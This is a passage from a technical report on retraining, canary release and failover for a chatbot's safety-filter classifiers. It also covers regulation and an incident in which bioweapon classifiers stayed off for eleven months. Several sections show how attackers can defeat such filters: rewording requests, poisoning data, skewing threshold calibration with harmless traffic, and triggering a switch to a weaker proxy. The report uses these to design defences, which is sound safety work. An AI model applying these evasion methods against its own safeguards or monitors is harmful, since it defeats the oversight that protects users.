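The three-stage plan assumes that the team has already decided to retrain. Sadeghian and colleagues combine that decision with the staged release in a system called RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback). At each point, RAR either carries on, retrains, alerts a person while the old model stays in service, or returns to the previous model. They argue that most research on drift considers only retraining, although engineers routinely take the other actions too.

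RAR retrains only if three conditions, which they call gates, hold together:

- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, which starts at the estimated beginning of the drift.
- The model's recent accuracy is at least five points below its accuracy before the drift. The earlier measurement stops 200 predictions before the estimated start, because detectors react late and the period just before an alarm already contains drifted data.

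If the detector raises an alarm but either of the other two gates fails, RAR sends an alert and increases monitoring. It can still retrain later if the missing labels arrive while the alarm is active.

A retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary. In the first stage, it decides 20% of requests until 300 of them have labels. In the second, it decides all requests until 600 more have labels, while the old model runs in shadow. RAR rolls back if the new model's accuracy falls more than a set margin below the old one's, if it does worse than always guessing the most common class, or if the input data looks corrupt. Signs of corruption include a feature that freezes at one value and an average that moves more than three standard deviations from normal.

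To be promoted, the new model must also do better than the old one on the inputs that exactly one of them got right. RAR uses the unsquared form of McNemar's statistic and keeps the old model if the value is below 1. A new model with no real advantage would reach 1 about 16% of the time. Sadeghian and colleagues describe this as a threshold on evidence, not a conventional significance test.

After a rollback, RAR temporarily blocks retraining under rules that depend on the cause. If corrupt data caused the rollback, RAR forbids retraining until 200 consecutive inputs look clean or a long time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, the block is shorter, and RAR can lift it early if accuracy has collapsed, labels are available and the data is clean. A single fixed waiting period might be so short that the system retrains on data that is still corrupt, or so long that it can't respond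 to real drift that arrives soon after the rollback.

Late labels slow every step that measures accuracy. In the experiments, each label arrived 800 predictions after the input. A full cycle, from the start of the drift to promotion, took about 6,390 predictions, including 3,700 in the two canary stages. If the data changes again before the cycle ends, RAR is still adapting to the previous change. Checks on the input features need no labels, so they run immediately. If the labels stop arriving, the canary times out and RAR returns to the old model.

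Sadeghian and colleagues also considered and rejected a label-free stop rule that rolls back the new model whenever the two models disagree a lot. If the correct labels have reversed, a good new model disagrees with the outdated one on nearly every input, so the rule would reject it. The chatbot team faces a milder version of this problem after a policy change, so high disagreement in the canary should prompt human review rather than an automatic rollback.

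### How RAR performed

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams, eight real and five made by adding drift or corruption to real ones. They compared it with six other policies: never responding, only sending alerts, retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining at every alarm and deploying immediately, retraining at every alarm with a canary, and retraining when the expected gain exceeds the cost. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus the cost of its actions. The key setting in this score is the cost ratio, which is the cost of one retraining measured in wrong predictions.

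They had expected RAR to win almost everywhere, but it didn't. At a cost ratio of 1, the policy with the best average score on each stream was one of the two that retrain most readily, either on schedule or at every alarm. On four streams, RAR beat never responding, scheduled retraining and immediate deployment all at once, but only when the cost of retraining fell within a limited range.

| Stream | Underlying data | Cost ratios at which RAR beat all three |
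|---|---|---|
| Corruption followed by drift | Electricity prices | 41 to 1,013 |
| Natural drift | Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Added gradual drift | Forest cover | 162 to 1,984 |
| Added abrupt drift | Electricity prices | 237 to 961 |

These four streams come from only two data sets, so they are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be. The policy that weighs cost against gain did better against RAR, beating it on 10 of the 13 streams at cost ratios of 10 or less. At a ratio of 1,000, though, RAR won on five streams and clearly lost on seven.

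The results loosely fit the predicted effect of late labels. On three streams, the drifts were far enough apart for RAR to finish a cycle, and it beat immediate deployment on two of them at a cost ratio of 1. On four others, the drifts were too close together for RAR to finish a cycle, and it lost on three and showed no clear difference on the fourth. One of the two wins reversed when Sadeghian and colleagues used a different kind of classifier.

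RAR retrained before the drift had started between one eighth and one third as often as immediate deployment did. On a stream with subtle data corruption, it rolled back about nine times per run but still scored about 25,800 points lower than immediate deployment, equivalent to nearly 5% of all predictions. The separate holds made no measurable difference in the planned test. Sadeghian and colleagues afterwards built a stream in which a single waiting period would block the response to real drift. It did so in all 30 runs, while RAR with separate holds recovered in time and was 67.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% for the single waiting period. They present this as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of its size.

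### Why the canary lost, and why a safety filter differs

The least favourable result for staged release came from removing the canary. At a cost ratio of 1, RAR scored better without it on 11 of the 13 streams, worse on one and the same on another. RAR can't roll back without a canary, so the test removed both. On the forest data, the gain was about 14,000 points, or 2.5% of all predictions. The canary had rejected many new models that would have helped, and the version without it retrained 99 times per run instead of about 61. With 600 labels, the promotion test can reliably detect only differences of roughly two to three percentage points, and results on so few inputs may not hold for the next 10,000.

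All errors are weighted equally in these experiments. Suppose a candidate removes 300 false positives a day from the chatbot filter and adds 100 misses. It is 200 points a day better by RAR's score. If a miss is as bad as 50 false positives, the candidate is 4,700 points a day worse. It breaks even if a miss is as bad as three false positives. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings may change when one kind of error matters more than the other, particularly where one class is rare.

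With RAR's default settings, the chatbot team could even promote a filter that flags nothing. It would make 1,000 errors a day, compared with the main model's 1,100, so it would pass the accuracy margin. It would also pass the baseline check, which only requires matching a policy of always guessing the most common class. In a 600-exchange test, the two models would disagree about once. At least a quarter of the time, the main model's only flag would be a false positive, and the useless filter would reach the required value of 1. Any team that borrows RAR's design for rare harm should therefore measure recall and false positives separately and collect harmful examples deliberately.

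The experiments also differ from the chatbot's filter in how long a bad model does damage. In a data stream, a poor update lowers accuracy somewhat until the next retraining. Attackers who discover a weak filter will send more harmful requests for as long as it stays in use. Sadeghian and colleagues built one stream with corrupted data meant to spoil a retrained model, but no stream included an attacker who tampered with the training data to get particular inputs accepted. Every prediction in the streams also got a label eventually, whereas most of the chatbot filter's misses never get one.

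When misses do serious harm, however, a slow release isn't always better, because it keeps a failing model in place for longer. If a campaign gets 400 harmful exchanges a day past the main model, nearly 4,000 will get through during the ten days of canary and wider share, even if the candidate would catch them all. Always deploying the new model also did no overall harm in the replays by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues. The chatbot team can reduce the harm from the delay by blocking an exchange when either model flags it. On the example day, this would catch 970 harmful exchanges instead of 900 and raise false positives from 1,000 to 1,430. The service could accept the extra false positives during a campaign while the candidate goes through the normal stages.

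### Who decides

It makes sense to automate stopping the rollout and leave the final promotion to a person. A stop returns the service to a model the team knows, and a program can trigger it within minutes at any hour. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining, and advise keeping a person involved in fields such as credit and healthcare. The chatbot service should therefore page an engineer at every rollback, especially if the old model is missing an active campaign.

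The argument for automatic promotion is that people add little to routine decisions. If a team retrains every month and every check passes, a tired manager will probably approve the candidate without reading the results. A program applies the same rule each time, and the team can test that rule on past candidates. But a program can act only on what its checks measure. An attacker who lowers a wording's score by 0.04 a month passes every check, while a reviewer may know that appeals about that wording have been unusually frequent.

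For routine retraining, the team can let a program move the candidate from the canary to the wider share if it meets the written conditions. People set the margins in advance, approve full service, and approve any candidate that has new inputs or follows a new policy, because these decisions need judgement. The person who approves full service should not have built the candidate. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, calls this kind of review "effective challenge". It requires reviewers with the expertise to criticise a model, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed.

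The regulators expect a bank to validate a model before first use, but accept that it may urgently need the model sooner. In that case they advise the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A chatbot team could write a similar rule that lets the on-call manager skip the wider stage during an attack, but not the curated test set. The approval would expire after three days unless the accountable manager renewed it.

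### Rules on changing a deployed model

In some fields, the law or a regulator limits how freely an organisation can replace a model. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a predetermined change control plan that the manufacturer submits with the device, as described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should list the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need a new application. The law firm Knobbe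 Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding.

The format would also suit an unregulated team. The chatbot team's plan could cover monthly retraining with the same inputs and design, as long as recall on each type of harmful request drops by no more than two points and daily false positives stay below 1,000. Adding account features to the main model or changing the policy that defines harm would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

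The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", once the rules for high-risk systems apply. The assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance, in the assessment and the technical documentation, don't count. As with the FDA's plans, a provider that describes its retraining beforehand avoids repeating the assessment. An ordinary chatbot filter is unlikely to be high-risk in itself, but a model that decides who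 gets a loan can be.

US banks have had more freedom in how they manage model risk since April 2026, when new guidance replaced the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter, SR 11-7. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises the new guidance. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. It covers conventional fraud classifiers but excludes generative AI, such as a customer-service chatbot that writes its own replies, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself.

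The OCC filled part of that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests using stricter controls, more direct human oversight and more independent validation as the possible consequences of a failure grow. It judges risk by those consequences rather than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. The framework sets no new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (30 November 2026) that the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic.

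Regulators haven't settled how to treat limited trials such as canary releases. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked for comments on how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments. A bank can better show that a trial was controlled by keeping a dated record of each stage's conditions, results and approvals. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may consider whether a bank keeps records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and has procedures for suspending the system and reversing harmful actions.

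## Replacing the main model with a proxy safely

A proxy that has run in shadow mode for months is a natural replacement for the main model because the team has a long record of its answers on live traffic. But the team chose it because its errors differ from the main model's, which doesn't make it a better classifier. It has also never had to block a reply while a user waited.

A team can spend weeks on tests before a planned promotion because the main model still works. In a failover, the main model has stopped working or the team no longer trusts its output. At a million exchanges a day, an hour without any filter lets about 42 harmful exchanges through, so the team has to rely on work it did beforehand. Bursztein advises developing and testing an incident process in advance, including controls that delay or halt processing and a list of people to call.

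### A checklist for each case

For a planned promotion, the team should:

1. Put the proxy through the same curated test set, paired comparison and staged release as any other candidate.
2. Set its threshold on normal traffic and check the result on labelled exchanges.
3. Start a new proxy in shadow mode at least 30 days before the switch, to take the promoted one's place.
4. Send the proxy one and a half times the peak traffic for an hour and measure how long it takes to answer.
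5. Sign the approved files and rehearse the return to the old main model.
6. Move accounts over in stages and keep the old main model in shadow mode for a month.
7. Recalculate the normal disagreement rates and alarm limits for the remaining proxies.

For a failover, the team should already have a tested stand-in and a stored threshold for each likely fault. Then it should:

1. Page the on-call engineer and the manager who can approve a switch.
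2. Check the feeds and recent releases. If a release caused the fault, roll it back and go to step 6.
3. If the main model still answers, label 100 of the new disagreements before replacing it.
4. Choose a stand-in that doesn't share the fault, and verify its signature and threshold.
5. Let the stand-in block exchanges alongside the main model, or replace the main model if its own decisions are useless.
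6. Within ten minutes, compare the number of flags with the expected number, count the exchanges without a score, and confirm that blocked replies really stop.
7. Keep the new arrangement for at least 24 hours unless it fails too.
8. Record the evidence and the approvals, and let the approval expire after three days.

If the main model returns no scores, a program should switch to the proxy immediately, then page people. The evidence in step 3 matters only when the main model still returns scores but someone believes they are wrong.

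### Matching the threshold

Suppose D flags 2,300 exchanges a day in shadow mode at its own threshold of 0.8. If an engineer gives it the main model's threshold of 0.5 instead, it flags 10,000. At most 1,000 of these can be harmful, so the service wrongly blocks at least 9,000 exchanges a day, nine times as many as before.

The same problem arises whenever a company replaces a model whose scores feed fixed rules. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes how Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, serves scores to dozens of banks that each set their own thresholds. In its example, a threshold of 0.9 flags 1% of transactions with one model version and 5% or 0.1% with the next. A more accurate model can therefore still disrupt its users, as Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* also points out.

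The team can match D's threshold to the main model's using only stored scores. The main model flags 1,900 of a million exchanges each day, or 0.19%. The team takes D's 14 million scores from 14 normal days and finds the 26,600th highest, which is the score that 0.19% of them reach. If that score is 0.83, setting the threshold there makes D flag about 1,900 exchanges a day, so the reviewers' workload stays the same.

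D and the main model each flag 1,900 exchanges, but perhaps 880 of D's are harmful, compared with 900 of the main model's. The two models also flag partly different exchanges, so some users whose messages always went through will now see refusals. *Rank Distillation*, a FICO paper, describes the same effect in card fraud, where a retrained model moves customers between score bands and disrupts rules that the bank tuned to the old model. The team should therefore label a sample at the new threshold before it relies on D.

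If other parts of the service use the score too, one threshold isn't enough. Suppose the service blocks a reply at a main-model score of 0.5 and suspends the account at 0.9. Feedzai's method, quantile mapping, converts every score from the new model into the old model's scale. It finds pairs of scores that the same share of normal traffic exceeds and draws straight lines between them. If D's 0.83 corresponds to the main model's 0.5, and D's 0.95 to 0.9, then a D score of 0.89 becomes

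0.5 + (0.89 − 0.83) × (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.83) = 0.7

The mapping never changes the order of the scores, so it can't make D better or worse at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

Correia and colleagues also give the amount of traffic that matching requires. Among n exchanges of which a share a exceeds the threshold, the count varies by chance with a relative error of about √((1 − a)/(na)). For a relative error of at most δ, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives

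n ≈ z²(1 − a) / (δ²a)

For a = 0.19% and δ = 10%, n is about 202,000 exchanges, or five hours of the chatbot's traffic. The team should use whole days, because night-time users differ from daytime ones. Vietnamese has 60,000 exchanges a day, so a separate threshold for it would need more than three days of data.

Feedzai's results show why the data should come from the live service. For a new client, Feedzai first estimated the mapping from its models' training data. In the client's real traffic, nearly 18 times as many transactions as intended scored above 0.9. After Feedzai fitted the mapping to the client's own transactions, the excess in the band from 0.7 to 0.8 fell from 207% to 7%. For another client, Correia and colleagues calculated that if Feedzai had added a third model to a pair and kept the old mapping, every band above 0.1 would have held too few transactions, so the client would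 have missed fraud. The caption to their chart, however, describes the same result as too many alerts. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it covers ordinary updates, not emergencies.

### Why attack traffic gives the wrong threshold

During an incident, the most recent traffic is the worst choice for setting D's threshold, although it is the easiest to use. Suppose a campaign gets 2,000 harmful exchanges a day past the main model, and D scores 1,800 of them above 0.83, the threshold set on normal traffic. D then flags 3,700 exchanges a day. If the team instead sets the threshold on traffic from the day of the attack so that D flags 1,900, the filter must let through at least 1,100 of the 3,000 harmful exchanges, even if D scores every harmful exchange above every harmless one.

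Sift's *Models in Disguise* rejects defining a fraud score as a percentile of recent traffic, because the share of blocked orders would stay constant even when the real fraud rate changed. A score of 90 would mean that an order looked more suspicious than 90% of orders at around the same time.

Attackers could also exploit such a rule. If they send 10,000 harmless messages that D scores above 0.95, those messages fill the top 1,900 places and push the threshold above 0.95. A harmful campaign that scores 0.9 then gets through. Correia and colleagues plan to refit Feedzai's mapping automatically when the score distribution drifts. Automatic refitting may suit a bank whose analysts can read only a fixed number of alerts, but in a safety filter it could adjust to an attack as if it were ordinary traffic.

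The chatbot team can recalculate the threshold every week from traffic that is at least two weeks old, leaving out any day on which it has since found an attack. The stored threshold will be slightly out of date if ordinary traffic is drifting. After a launch in a new country, for example, D may flag 2,500 exchanges a day at that threshold. The team should label some of the extra flags before changing the threshold, because the increase could also come from harmful exchanges.

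### Choosing a stand-in that doesn't share the fault

The right stand-in depends on the main model's fault, so it is not always the ensemble's most accurate member. Proxy A, for example, matches the main model's accuracy but would miss almost the same reworded requests, so it would help little if those misses were the reason for the replacement.

| Fault in the main model | Models that probably share it | Better choice |
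|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | None | The previous main model |
| Poisoned training data | A, D and E, if they learned from the same appeals | The previous main model or B, if their data predates the poisoning |
| Requests reworded to evade the filter | A, probably B | D or E, alongside the main model |
| Text missing from the classifiers' input | A, B and D | E, with C as a second check |

None of these choices is certain to work. D may miss part of the same campaign, and C can't classify a message by what it asks for. Before switching, the team should test the stand-in on 50 confirmed examples from the incident, which takes minutes. If D flags only eight of the 50, switching to it would achieve little.

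When the main model has a blind spot but otherwise works, adding D is safer than replacing the main model with D. If the service blocks an exchange when either model flags it, and D keeps its own threshold of 0.8, the two together catch 945 of the usual 1,000 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 1,755 harmless ones. D alone at the matched threshold catches 880 and wrongly flags 1,020. The combination produces 735 more false positives a day, but it still catches everything the main model would have caught.

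### When an attacker wants the switch

Attackers can deliberately trigger an automatic switch. Suppose D catches 60% of requests for help with fraud, while the main model catches 95%. A group seeking such help could send 400 harmless messages a day of a kind that D tends to flag, such as medical case notes full of drug names. D's disagreements with the main model would rise from 1,200 to 1,600 a day, above the alarm limit of 1,470. If the alarm replaced the main model with D, the share of fraud requests that get through would rise from 5% to 40%.

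The group doesn't need to know how D works. It can send batches of unusual messages and see whether the service's refusals change soon afterwards. If the switch were visible and immediate, the group could tell which batch worked.

In 2014, Google researchers described POODLE, an attack on encrypted connections that exploited a comparable weakness in web browsers. Browsers that failed to connect with a modern protocol would retry with SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996. An attacker who could interrupt the connection could make the modern attempts fail and then exploit a flaw in SSL 3.0. Browser makers responded by removing the fallback.

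A chatbot team needs a fallback, but it can require evidence that the attacker doesn't control before switching to it. In under two hours, one reviewer can label 100 of the exchanges that only D flags. As in the earlier labelling example, only a real evasion campaign would yield dozens of harmful ones. Bursztein similarly recommends against linking user reports directly to penalties, because attackers will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

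The team can also let a program add D to the main model without approval, but allow only a person to remove the main model. An attacker who triggers an alarm then faces a stricter filter. Someone who only wants to annoy the chatbot's users could still trigger the alarm and cause several hundred extra refusals a day, but reviewers would discover this from the same 100 labels.

### Switching back and forth

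The disagreement rate between two models doesn't depend on which one is the main model. If D and the main model differ on 1,600 exchanges a day, they will still differ on 1,600 after D takes over and the old main model moves into shadow mode. A rule that switches models whenever the count exceeds 1,470 would therefore switch them every day. Attackers with a wording that only the old main model misses would wait until it was the main model again.

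The condition for returning to the main model must therefore differ from the condition for leaving it. The team could require that it has found and fixed the cause, and that the old main model, still in shadow mode, beats the proxy on newly labelled disagreements. Waiting at least 24 hours gives the team a day's labels for this comparison. RAR uses separate holds for corrupted data and poor models, which suggests that the waiting time should also depend on the cause.

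With a fixed holding time, an attacker who forces a switch knows that the weaker model will stay in place for a day. The hold should therefore apply only to removing models, so that the on-call engineer can add another proxy within minutes if the stand-in misses a confirmed campaign.

### Carrying the full load

In shadow mode, a proxy can fall behind at busy times and catch up at night, but a live filter has to answer while the user waits. Suppose the chatbot's million daily exchanges, which average about 12 a second, reach 35 a second at the evening peak. If D's machines can process 15 a second, they cope easily in shadow mode. In live service, the backlog would grow at the peak by 20 exchanges a second, or 72,000 an hour. A team that runs D on a tenth of the traffic to save money may have to increase its capacity tenfold within minutes when D goes live.

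Spare capacity is expensive because the filters need a lot of computing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's first generation of safety classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to serve the chatbot. Keeping a second full-size filter ready for every exchange would add roughly the same again, while the smaller D would need about a third of that. One compromise is to give D the old main model's machines in a failover and leave the old main model only enough capacity for a random tenth of the traffic. The old main model could still be compared with D, but would need more machines before it could handle all the traffic again.

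New machines also need time to start, so a stand-in should already be running. Feedzai sends artificial requests to each new copy of its scoring program for about 15 minutes before giving it real traffic, because the program is slow until the computer has optimised its most-used parts. During one update, it kept a minimum number of copies running and moved traffic over gradually, and nearly all responses took less than 30 milliseconds throughout. At the chatbot's average rate, 15 minutes without a filter would mean about 10,400 unchecked exchanges, around ten of them harmful.

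### Losing a hidden checker

Once D decides live exchanges, attackers can probe it and learn what it responds to. The old main model can take D's place in shadow mode, but it makes a poor hidden checker because attackers learned how it behaves while it was live. They can check any wording they prepare for D against what they know about the old model. If D later returns to shadow mode, attackers will still know what they learned about it.

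Sethi and Kantardzic warn of a similar loss when a team retrains Predict-Detect and reassigns the features, which exposes some of the hidden ones. Reassignment can produce better models, because an attack changes which features are useful. However, an attacker who collects information over several rounds could eventually learn about most of the features and launch a much stronger attack. Sethi and Kantardzic found no documented case of this, but still advise keeping the old division of features as long as models trained on it perform well enough in cross-validation.

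Their figures suggest a way to build a reserve. They divided the features of five security data sets into as many separate groups as possible while keeping even the weakest group's model within ten percentage points of a model that used every feature. Two spam data sets allowed ten groups, a mouse-movement data set nine, a network intrusion data set four and a phishing data set three. With ten groups, a team could use some in the live model, some in the hidden proxies, and keep the rest for new proxies. The weakest models in such a division are much less accurate, so a reserve group is better suited to a checker than to a stand-in.

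After D is promoted, the chatbot team restores the ensemble in two steps. The first can be done the same day, using stored scores to calculate how often A, B, C and E would each have disagreed with D over the past month at D's new threshold. The second step, adding a replacement for D, takes longer. The replacement, perhaps built on a third company's base model, can't score last month's exchanges because the service has deleted most of the text. It needs about 30 normal days in shadow mode before its alarm limit is reliable, and collecting them may take longer if an attack is under way. A planned promotion avoids this gap if the new proxy starts running in shadow mode before D is promoted.

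The team should also ask what each remaining proxy now adds. Proxy A is a near-copy of the old main model, which now runs in shadow mode, so the two will usually agree. The team can switch A off and use its computing capacity for the replacement.

### Rolling back and controlling the switch

A rollback should restore everything that determined the old model's decisions, including its threshold, text-cleaning step and feature definitions. If the data pipeline stopped calculating a feature after the promotion, the old model will receive blanks. Keeping the old model in shadow mode for a month exposes this problem before anyone needs to roll back, because its scores would change on the day the feature disappeared.

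Switching models can be a small change. In Feedzai's system, clients request a type of score, such as card fraud, without naming a model. Feedzai's configuration file lists one live model and any number of shadow models for each type, so promotion means changing one line and restarting the servers in turn. Rolling back means restoring the line. Sadeghian and colleagues accordingly set the cost of a rollback at a fifth of the cost of retraining in their experiments. During a gradual restart, some servers use the new model and others the old one, so the chatbot service should keep each account on one model until the restart is over.

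Because a one-line change can replace the main model, the team should guard against mistakes and theft. When it approves a model, it can calculate a fingerprint of the weights, threshold and preprocessing code, and sign the result with a key that the training system can't use. The live service then refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. A valid signature proves only that the team approved the file, so it doesn't detect a model that somebody poisoned before approval. An attacker could also reinstall an old, weak version that has a valid signature, so the service needs a current list of permitted versions.

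No single account should be able to train a model, approve it and make it live. For each switch, the log should record the time, the people involved, the evidence, both model versions and the flag counts before and after. The people who operate the switch should not be able to delete the log.

### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind of control in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

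A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. Reviewers received no alerts, and nobody could have found the flagged traffic without going back to the raw transcripts. The company's previous risk report, published in February, hadn't considered the platforms a possible source of risk.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. The search relied on one model's judgement, and outside the tests staff read few transcripts that the model hadn't marked as suspicious, so the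 search can't rule out misuse that the model failed to recognise. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that similar undetected problems exist. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), the company raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

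In a separate incident, contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking biological classifiers. The company cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip.

A shadow ensemble attached to the same setting would have stopped along with the main model. The chatbot team can guard against this by sending a few known harmful test messages every hour through every route into the chatbot, including internal tools and contractors' platforms, and checking that the service blocks and logs each one. Blocking and logging should have separate settings, and any exemption should expire unless somebody renews it.

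### When no model is trusted

Sometimes every available model has the same fault, or none of them returns a score. Brief gaps are routine. Feedzai aims for 99.95% availability, and at that level a chatbot filter handling a million exchanges a day would leave an average of 500 a day without a score. The team needs to decide in advance how the service handles unscored exchanges. An unspecified default can be dangerous, as it was at Cloudflare, where older software gave every request a bot score of zero.

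The table compares the options for a full day in the chatbot case. It assumes that simple rules, such as a list of phrases and limits on new accounts, catch 500 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and wrongly stop 4,000 harmless ones. Reviewers take a minute per exchange and make mistakes 5% of the time.

| Response | Harmful exchanges delivered | Harmless exchanges refused | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
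| Block everything | 0 | 999,000 | 0 |
| Let everything through | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Send everything to people | 50 | 50,000 | 16,700 |
| Simple rules | 500 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Simple rules, with people checking what they stop | 525 | 200 | 75 |

Having people review every exchange would take nearly 2,800 reviewers working six hours each. Their 5% error rate would also cause more than ten times as many wrong refusals as the rules do, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. People are much more useful reviewing only the exchanges the rules flag, where 13 reviewers could release most of the harmless ones after a delay.

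The best automatic option depends on how many wrong refusals are as bad as delivering one harmful exchange. Simple rules prevent 500 harmful exchanges but wrongly refuse 4,000 harmless ones, so they are better than letting everything through if one harmful exchange is worse than eight wrong refusals. Blocking everything prevents another 500 but wrongly refuses 995,000 more, so it is better than simple rules only if one harmful exchange is worse than 1,990 wrong refusals.

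A single answer for all traffic is therefore unlikely to be right. Preventing help with weapons may justify thousands of refusals, but preventing a rude message may justify fewer than eight. Suppose that ten of the daily harmful exchanges concern weapons, and that 5,000 harmless ones mention the same subjects. The service could refuse all 5,010 and apply simple rules to everything else. It could also let established accounts continue while new ones wait, though attackers can buy old accounts.

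The figures for letting everything through apply only if attackers don't notice. If the filter stays off for long, they will send more attacks, so the best choice for ten minutes may not be the best for a day. The service can hold replies back for the first few minutes, as Bursztein suggests. A ten-minute hold would affect about 7,000 exchanges, seven of them harmful.

### Designs from control engineering

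Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a well-developed method called runtime assurance for a similar problem. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally operates the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. A monitor tracks the machine's state, such as its speed and angle, and switches to the simple controller if the machine is about to leave the region of states from which that controller can recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

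Later designs differ mainly in what happens after the switch. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan and colleagues proposed in 2020 for controllers based on neural networks, returns control to the network once the machine is safely inside the region again, and retrains the network in the meantime. Other designs use a filter instead of a switch. The filter checks each command from the complex controller and changes it only as much as safety requires. Letting D add its flags to the main model's is closer to the filter approach.

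The guarantee doesn't carry over to a content filter. Engineers can prove that a simple controller keeps an aircraft within set limits because physical laws and sensors define those limits. No formula defines a harmful message, so nobody can verify that a list of phrases will catch every one. Simple rules are easy to inspect, but in the example above they miss half the harm. The monitor's task is also harder because it can't observe a classifier's misses the way it can measure an aircraft's angle. And a delivered reply can't be taken back, whereas an aircraft can return to level flight.

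The idea of keeping the switch and the fallback much simpler than the system they protect does carry over. If the program that chooses between the main model and D is a large language model, attackers may be able to mislead it with the same messages they use against the main model. A short program with a few conditions, which a person can read in full, is easier to test and harder to manipulate.

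### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve robustness "through technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup model is allowed but not required. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

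These rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A bank that wants to use a shadow proxy as the backup for its credit model therefore has until December 2027 to show that the proxy works as one.
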